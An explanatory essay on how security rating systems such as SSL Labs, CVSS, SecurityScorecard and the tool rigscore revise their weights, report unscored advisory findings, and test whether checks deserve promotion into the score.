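SSL Labs changed its grades with a different aim. Browsers were about to drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1, old versions of the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and Qualys, which runs SSL Labs, wanted website owners to move off them too. In November 2018 a server that still accepted these versions could get an A+. From 31 January 2020 the same server got a B, according to Qualys' *SSL Labs Grade Change for TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1 Protocols* (2018). No new attack prompted the change. In 2017 the SSL Labs team had told a reader that practical attacks on TLS 1.0 did not exist, and that the grade would probably fall to B anyway.

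Qualys' *Announcing SSL Labs Grading Changes for 2017* (2016) says that the team reviews the criteria about once a year and means to make them stricter as the web improves. The team has sometimes moved well ahead of the web, as when it began to require TLS 1.2 for an A while only about 20 per cent of servers supported it, according to Ristic's *SSL Labs* (2014). In March 2025 it did the same with TLS 1.3, and servers without it now get an A- at best (Qualys, 2025). An A from SSL Labs means "good by this year's standards", which is what someone configuring a server today needs to know. It doesn't show whether a server has improved since 2018, and the share of websites with an A can fall in a year when web encryption gets better.

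Strict standards are easier to accept when they take effect on the date first announced. SSL Labs first set the cap for March 2020, then brought it forward to January. Because of the new date, one provider that still supported TLS 1.1 for customers with old browsers asked for more time on that version, and Qualys replied that it was following the browsers. How's My SSL?, which rates browsers and other programs that connect to websites, uses a gentler method. Its *TLS 1.3, 1.2, and post-quantum ranking changes* (2026) announced in May that the service would mark TLS 1.2 connections as "Improvable" from 14 June and as "Bad" from 14 December, so the first mark gives six months' warning of the second.

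CVSS comes closest to fixing its weights, because each version keeps its formula after a new one is released. Anyone can still calculate a version 2 score, for example. The first version appeared in February 2005, and later ones followed in 2007, 2015 and 2019 (Rapid7, 2023). Version 4.0 came out on 1 November 2023, and NVD has added version 4.0 scores to its pages for individual flaws.

The versions disagree substantially. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, compared versions 2 and 3 on 113 flaws in software from a reconstructed power-grid network. The average score rose from 6.37 to 7.55, and individual scores differed by 1.52 points on average and by as much as 5.70. The median rose from 5.8 to 7.5, so a company that urgently fixes everything above 7 would have included fewer than half of these flaws under version 2 and more than half under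 version 3. The subscore for how easy a flaw is to exploit showed a gap of 5.37 points, but much of that comes from a change of scale, since its maximum is 10 in version 2 and about 3.9 in version 3.

The group that maintains CVSS tried to limit such jumps in version 4.0. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), the group sorted some 15 million possible descriptions of a flaw into 270 sets and repeatedly asked experts which of two sets was more severe. It then ranked the sets with Elo, the method chess federations use to rank players from game results. To keep "high" and "critical" roughly where they had been in version 3, members marked the boundaries on the ranked list, and the group took the average. Only 5 of more than 30 members did so. This is a good way to set weights without considering anyone's product, because the experts judged abstract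 descriptions. The outcome is still the opinion of a few volunteers, and it may be wrong even though freezing it keeps it stable.

Bitsight, SecurityScorecard and many of the companies they rate support the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Principles for Fair and Accurate Security Ratings* (2017). The Principles ask, as a minimum, for "reasonable notice" before a change of method and a clear account of how existing ratings may be affected. One reason, according to Beauchesne, is that sudden changes disrupt the risk models of companies that use ratings as an input. The Principles do not say how many days' notice is reasonable or require a firm to keep the old formula running. They bar commercial agreements from directly affecting an organisation's rating, but a firm could choose new weights that favour its largest customers as a group without breaking that rule, because the weights apply to everyone.

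Credit rating agencies must follow a firmer rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (2020) requires them to publish material changes to their methods, the reasons for those changes, and how likely current ratings are to change. They must also announce any significant error they find in a method, which the Principles do not require.

### Old and new side by side

A publisher can revise its score and still keep most of the benefits of a freeze if it holds the formula fixed within each version, gives every change a new version number, and reports both versions for a while before retiring the old one. Since 2017, SSL Labs has shown current and future grades together when a change is coming. One user reported that year that his server had an A+ and a future C. SecurityScorecard showed two scores for almost seven months before it switched to the new one in April 2024.

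Two versions of a score can confuse people, and SecurityScorecard's customers asked which one to watch. The company answered that fixing problems would raise both, though by different amounts. That is true, but a gate or a contract can use only one. The parties should agree in advance which version counts and until what date, or each will prefer the one that suits it.

Old scores are easier to interpret if the publisher also keeps a record of what changed. The *Scoring Changelog* for Hotspots, a small software tool, has an entry for every release that alters the scoring, with a table of the old and new values. The developers write the entry in the same code change, so they cannot easily forget it.

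A sensitivity analysis shows how much a result depends on the choice of weights. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, propose one for their benchmark, which tests whether robots stay within the limits people set for them. The benchmark's formula has 22 weights, none based on data. They recommend ranking the robots under at least three sets of weights and flagging every pair whose order changes.

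The same test works for rigscore. Project A, described above, scores zero for tool servers and skill files. Project B has passwords in its code and configuration files, loose file permissions and no git hooks, but passes everything else.

| Weights | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| v0.3.0 | 70 | 68 |
| v2.0.0 | 76 | 78 |
| All 13 current checks equal | 85 | 69 |

A is ahead under two sets of weights and B under the third, so a buyer should not choose between them on the total. The publisher could also give a range for each score. If each weight in version 2.0.0 might reasonably be a fifth higher or lower, A's score could be anywhere from 68 to 83, which covers both a C and a B. This range would show readers that the 76 is less exact than it looks.

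Scales need the same scrutiny as weights. Hellsten and colleagues suggest a composite that adds a flaw's CVSS score, out of 10, its EPSS score, an estimate between 0 and 1 of the chance that someone will exploit it within 30 days, and a third component for urgency. With equal weights and equal urgency, a flaw with a CVSS score of 9 and a 1 per cent chance of exploitation ranks above one with a CVSS score of 6 and a 90 per cent chance. Multiplying EPSS by 10, so that both scales have the same length, reverses the order without changing the weights. Hellsten and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of weights is subjective and can change the priorities substantially, and they call the composite an aid to setting priorities, not an objective measure of risk.

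### Public formula, secret questions

An organization can publish a benchmark's weights without publishing the test. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks for AI systems, does this with AILuminate, which measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers. It publishes the kinds of hazard the benchmark covers, the grading method, and some practice prompts. It keeps the prompts behind official results secret, so a developer can't simply train a chatbot to refuse only those.

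The public practice prompts can also help show whether a developer has trained a chatbot on them. If the chatbot gives unsafe answers to 1 per cent of these prompts and 5 per cent of equally difficult secret ones, the developer probably has, deliberately or not.

The prompts do not stay secret indefinitely, however. When a developer runs the chatbot on its own servers, every official test leaves the prompts in the developer's logs, so the publisher has to replace them from time to time. New prompts can change the score by chance. If a chatbot fails on 5 per cent of all possible prompts, two tests of the same chatbot, each with 400 new prompts, could differ by 3 percentage points. With 12,000 prompts each, the difference would rarely exceed about half a point. Qin and colleagues provide both fixed sets of scenarios for comparing systems and randomly generated ones for testing whether good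 behaviour carries over to new situations.

Varying a check works only where it has many equivalent versions. An assessor can choose different servers or send a different phishing email each year. Scorecard's search for a security policy always looks for the same thing, and everyone knows what it is. The publisher would have to replace that search with something that can vary, such as a test vulnerability report sent to the project's address on an unannounced day.

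## Reporting some findings without scoring them

A publisher that is not ready to score a check can still run it and report what it finds. The finding appears with a severity and a suggested remedy, like any other, but the check has a weight of zero, so the total score is the same whether it passes or fails. Such a result is an advisory finding, though some publishers call it informational, report-only or preview.

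One of rigscore's seven advisory checks looks for AI services that accept connections from other machines. A program such as Ollama, which runs language models on a developer's computer, usually needs to accept connections only from that computer, but many setup guides tell users to open it to every network the machine is on. This is a small risk behind a home router, but on a rented cloud server it may let strangers use the model and see prompts and access keys.

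### Checks that are still on trial

Back Road Creative, the account that publishes rigscore's code, introduced the network check at zero weight to get feedback on false positives (findings that turn out to be wrong), according to its release notes, *rigscore v0.5.0*.

Another of rigscore's advisory checks shows why a trial is sensible. It looks for instructions that refer to files that no longer exist, and it reported 143 in one home folder. headlessmode then corrected how the tool read file names with line numbers attached, and let users exempt references to other repositories. The count fell to 12, which suggests that about nine in ten of the original reports were mistaken. In a scored check, seven warnings are enough to reduce the result to zero.

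A publisher learns little from a trial unless somebody collects the results. rigscore sends no usage data, so headlessmode hears only from users who write in, and users have little reason to report a correct finding. The network check still had no weight in version 2.0.0, and neither did a check of Windows settings that Back Road Creative had already listed as advisory in version 0.4.0.

In one of its trials, SecurityScorecard left eight kinds of finding about known software flaws unscored when it introduced a new formula in April 2024. SecurityScorecard's *All CVSS v3 Issue types have a Low Severity* explains that the company collected more data and began to score these findings on 24 July. It put all eight in the lowest severity category that counts towards the score, even those with "critical" in their names, because they were only weakly linked to breaches.

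Trials can also end with a check losing its weight. Drift is a small tool that looks for signs that code is becoming harder to maintain. An early version gave 17 per cent of the total to a check for files that change unusually often. Drift's *Scoring Model* now lists that check's weight as zero until the developers validate it again.

Advisory checks also let a publisher respond to an emergency without changing weights it has frozen. SecurityScorecard added seven informational checks for specific new critical flaws, so customers got a warning at once and no scores changed. The company later covered the same flaws through its ordinary checks and retired the seven in 2026.

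### Findings that need judgement

Some uncertainty remains however long the trial lasts. UpGuard, which rates companies from outside, can often read a software version from a website and look up the flaws in that version. Many of those flaws affect only certain set-ups, and only the company knows whether it has one. Tyas Tunggal, in *Why do some risks appear as informational?*, says that UpGuard leaves such findings unscored and asks the company to check them. If UpGuard has a test that confirms a particular flaw, it scores the result.

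rigscore's network check is both new and dependent on judgement. The tool can establish that a service accepts outside connections, but the developer may have intended this and put a login page in front of it. Data on false positives would not tell the tool which developers had done so.

Version 4.0 of CVSS, the system for rating the severity of software flaws, has six supplemental metrics. One records whether attackers could automate an attack, from finding targets to breaking in. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) specifies that none of the six changes the score and that each organisation decides how much they matter to it. INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0*, from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes them as especially useful for infrastructure and industrial systems.

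The information still has to reach the people who would use it. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* says that the US database does not assess supplemental metrics, so a company that relies on NVD's assessments will not learn from them whether an attack can be automated.

### Checks that are easy to fake

A zero weight also removes the reward for faking a result. None of the publishers above gives this as a reason, but a zero weight would suit rigscore's two keyword checks. As advisory checks, they would still remind people to write the rules, and adding an empty heading would no longer raise anyone's grade. However, honest developers would also lose their points for writing real rules.

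Publishers that sell security products have a related problem, because their scores can reward customers for buying those products. Microsoft Defender for Cloud checks customers' cloud systems and gives them a score, separate from the one for Microsoft 365. Microsoft's *Secure score in Defender for Cloud* lists zero points for turning on Defender's own plans, some of which cost money. Whatever the reason, customers can't raise their score by buying those plans. But another group of recommendations, worth 2 points, steers customers who have no software for detecting attacks on their machines towards Microsoft's own.

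### How advisory findings can still affect the score

A check with a weight of zero can still affect the score. headlessmode writes in the notes for rigscore 1.0.0 that new advisory checks "can no longer drag the score down", so presumably they once could. The cause was the rule that lowers a score when too few checks apply.

The notes don't give the old calculation, but a simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose a project scores 90 on a tool with ten scored checks, five of which apply to it, and the tool scales the score down whenever fewer than half of all checks apply. The publisher then adds an advisory check that carries no weight and finds nothing to examine, so 5 of 11 checks now apply, or 45 per cent. The tool multiplies 90 by 0.45 and reports 41, which drops the project from an A to a D.

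SecurityScorecard's account of its May 2026 changes has a similar inconsistency. The company says that removing informational issues cannot affect a score. But it lists an issue about websites that use online file storage as informational both before and after the changes, and says that each occurrence now lowers the score by less than it did. The company may be using "informational" in two senses, but a customer cannot tell from the label whether fixing the issue will earn points.

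A publisher can test for such leaks before each release by taking a set of sample projects, changing every advisory result from pass to fail and then to "not applicable", and checking that no project's total score changes.

### Whether people fix what earns no points

The main objection to advisory findings is that people will ignore them and work on the findings that earn points.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes recommended settings for common software, used to label each recommendation "scored" or "not scored", depending on whether a tool could check it automatically. CIS (2021) reports that many members wrongly took "not scored" to mean less important, so it changed the labels to "automated" and "manual". CIS calls the two kinds equally important, but its assessment tool still leaves manual recommendations out of the score. The new labels correct the misunderstanding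 but give a busy administrator no more reason to do the manual work.

Microsoft's customers faced this choice while Defender for Cloud was replacing broad recommendations with more detailed ones, because only the broad ones counted towards the score. Microsoft's *Transition from grouped to individual recommendations in Defender for Cloud* advised customers to use the detailed ones to reduce risk and to keep watching the score for compliance and reporting. A manager judged on the score would have had good reason to work on the broad ones instead. According to Microsoft's *What's new in Defender for Cloud features*, the detailed recommendations began to count on 5 May 2026.

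Most figures on how often people act on findings come from tools that scan source code for faults. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey of research, describes a study in which developers never dealt with 56 per cent of security warnings. They fixed more of the warnings that gave enough context to understand the problem, so a clear remedy probably matters a good deal.

Google's experience suggests that consequences matter too. *Lessons from building static analysis tools at Google* describes how engineers ignored a dashboard of faults and left 84 per cent unfixed when the tool's team filed them as bug reports. Checks that stopped the code from compiling worked much better, but a dedicated team first had to fix every existing fault in the company's code.

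These figures show that people neglect many findings that have no consequences, but not how much a score would reduce that neglect, because neither figure compares scored findings with unscored ones. A publisher could find out by attaching points to a new check for a randomly chosen half of its users and comparing how much each half had repaired after three months.

### A serious finding beside an A

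Suppose a developer's tool server runs on a cloud machine and accepts commands from anyone on the internet. Rigscore's network check reports this as critical but doesn't count toward the score. If every scored check passes, the project scores 100, gets an A, and passes any gate based on the total. A manager who sees only the grade won't know about the problem.

Larger systems can also report findings without scoring them. In June 2026 Microsoft added preview recommendations for two Amazon data services, including checks for public access and for access without a login. A customer who failed one of these checks would lose no points, although Microsoft asks customers to fix preview findings where they can.

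Scoring the network check would not solve the problem. If headlessmode made the check worth 14 points, as much as any other check, the exposed project would get 100 points out of 114. That is a score of 88, a B, which would still pass the default gate of 70.

A separate blocking rule, or veto, would stop this release. Bernstein's *Extended static analysis* describes a software project in which high and critical findings from one scanner fail the build, while several other tools only report theirs. A false positive does far more harm when it blocks a release than when it deducts a few points, so a check that is too unreliable to score is usually too unreliable to block every release it flags. The rule should therefore cover only the most serious findings, and a named person should be able to lift the block.

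Another option is to require developers to respond in writing to each advisory finding, saying that they have fixed it, accept the risk or believe the tool is wrong. At ten minutes each, 40 findings a month would take less than seven hours. If users agreed to share their responses, they would also provide the evidence on false positives that headlessmode lacks. But people in a hurry will write "accepted" for every finding, so somebody has to read a sample of the responses.

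Anyone who relies on the score also needs to see the responses to findings. Nethermind's AuditAgent, which uses language models to look for flaws in code, lets users exclude findings they consider false. According to Nethermind's *How Your Security Scan Score is Calculated*, one serious finding caps the score at 69, and an excluded finding no longer counts, whatever reason the user picks. If that finding is the only one, excluding it raises the score from 69 to 100. A buyer who sees the 100 should also see the exclusion and the reason for it.

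A deadline for promoting or dropping a check would keep trials from continuing indefinitely. A year should be enough for a tool with many users. The deadline makes sense only for checks on trial. A finding that will always need judgement should stay advisory and be labelled as such, because dropping it would lose useful information and scoring it would punish people for decisions that may be right.

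The best way to handle a serious finding is probably to block the release but let a developer lift the block by giving a written reason. Somebody then has to look at the open server before release, and a false positive takes ten minutes to clear instead of causing a missed deadline.

### A test for promotion

A publisher could use a test like the one below to decide on promotion. The pass marks are debatable, but the publisher should set them before looking at the results.

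| Question | Evidence | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Are the findings right? | 200 findings from 200 projects, examined by hand | At most 11 wrong |
| Does the check notice real faults? | 50 faults planted in test projects | At least 45 found |
| Does the fault matter? | Later incidents, or attempts to exploit it | See below |
| Can people fake a pass? | Two developers try for a day each | Neither succeeds without fixing the fault |

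The limit of 11 is meant to keep the share of wrong findings below 10 per cent. If the true share were 10 per cent, a sample of 200 would contain 11 or fewer wrong findings less than 2 per cent of the time. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2019), a blog post about code-analysis tools, reports that Google typically requires a share below 10 per cent and that the makers of one commercial tool aimed for one below 20 per cent.

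Smaller samples leave much more doubt. Drift's *Trust and Evidence* treats 30 examined findings as the minimum for a reliable figure on any one check. Even then, if 3 of the 30 are wrong, the true share of wrong findings could be from about 2 to 27 per cent. Drift's check for breaches of a program's intended structure had only 20 examined findings, yet its weight in the score is tied for the highest.

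Each finding should come from a different project, because one bug in a check can produce dozens of identical mistakes in a single project, as the 143 missing files showed. The projects should also resemble those the score will cover. Suppose a check catches every exposed service and wrongly flags 2 per cent of safe projects. If 200 of 1,000 projects are exposed, about 7 per cent of its findings are wrong. If only 20 are exposed, about half of the same check's findings are wrong.

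Evidence from incidents is the hardest to get. SecurityScorecard had such evidence for the two informational issues that it began to score in May 2026. If 2 per cent of companies without a fault have an incident in a year, and 4 per cent of companies with it do, a study would need about 1,140 companies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the fault raised the risk only to 3 per cent, the study would need about 3,800 in each group. The groups should also be similar in size and industry.

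A small publisher can't run such a study, but it can ask the owners of 50 flagged systems for permission to attack them. If a tester can use the fault to get into or take data from at least 40 of them, the check detects a fault that matters. The test doesn't show how often criminals exploit the fault, so it supports giving the check some weight better than it supports giving it a large weight.

No longer counting a check toward the score also calls for evidence. In June 2025 the company Halo Security stopped scoring nine kinds of finding, including weak encryption and several missing website protections. In *Updates to Risk Score Calculations and Issue Severities*, Hemenway (2025) attributes the change to customer feedback and says that changes in the score will now reflect issues that really increase exposure. That may well be true, but the announcement gives no figures on incidents, and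 customers benefit from losing fewer points. Halo still scores the same findings in scans for the payment card industry's security standard.

A newly promoted check usually starts with a small weight, which limits the harm if the check turns out to be unreliable. But the weight can be too small to matter. In April 2026, Drift's *Signal Reference* listed passwords left in source code as report-only. By May, the check counted towards the score with a weight of 0.01. Inconsistent naming has a weight of 0.04, so a team trying to raise its score has more to gain from renaming its functions than from removing its passwords.
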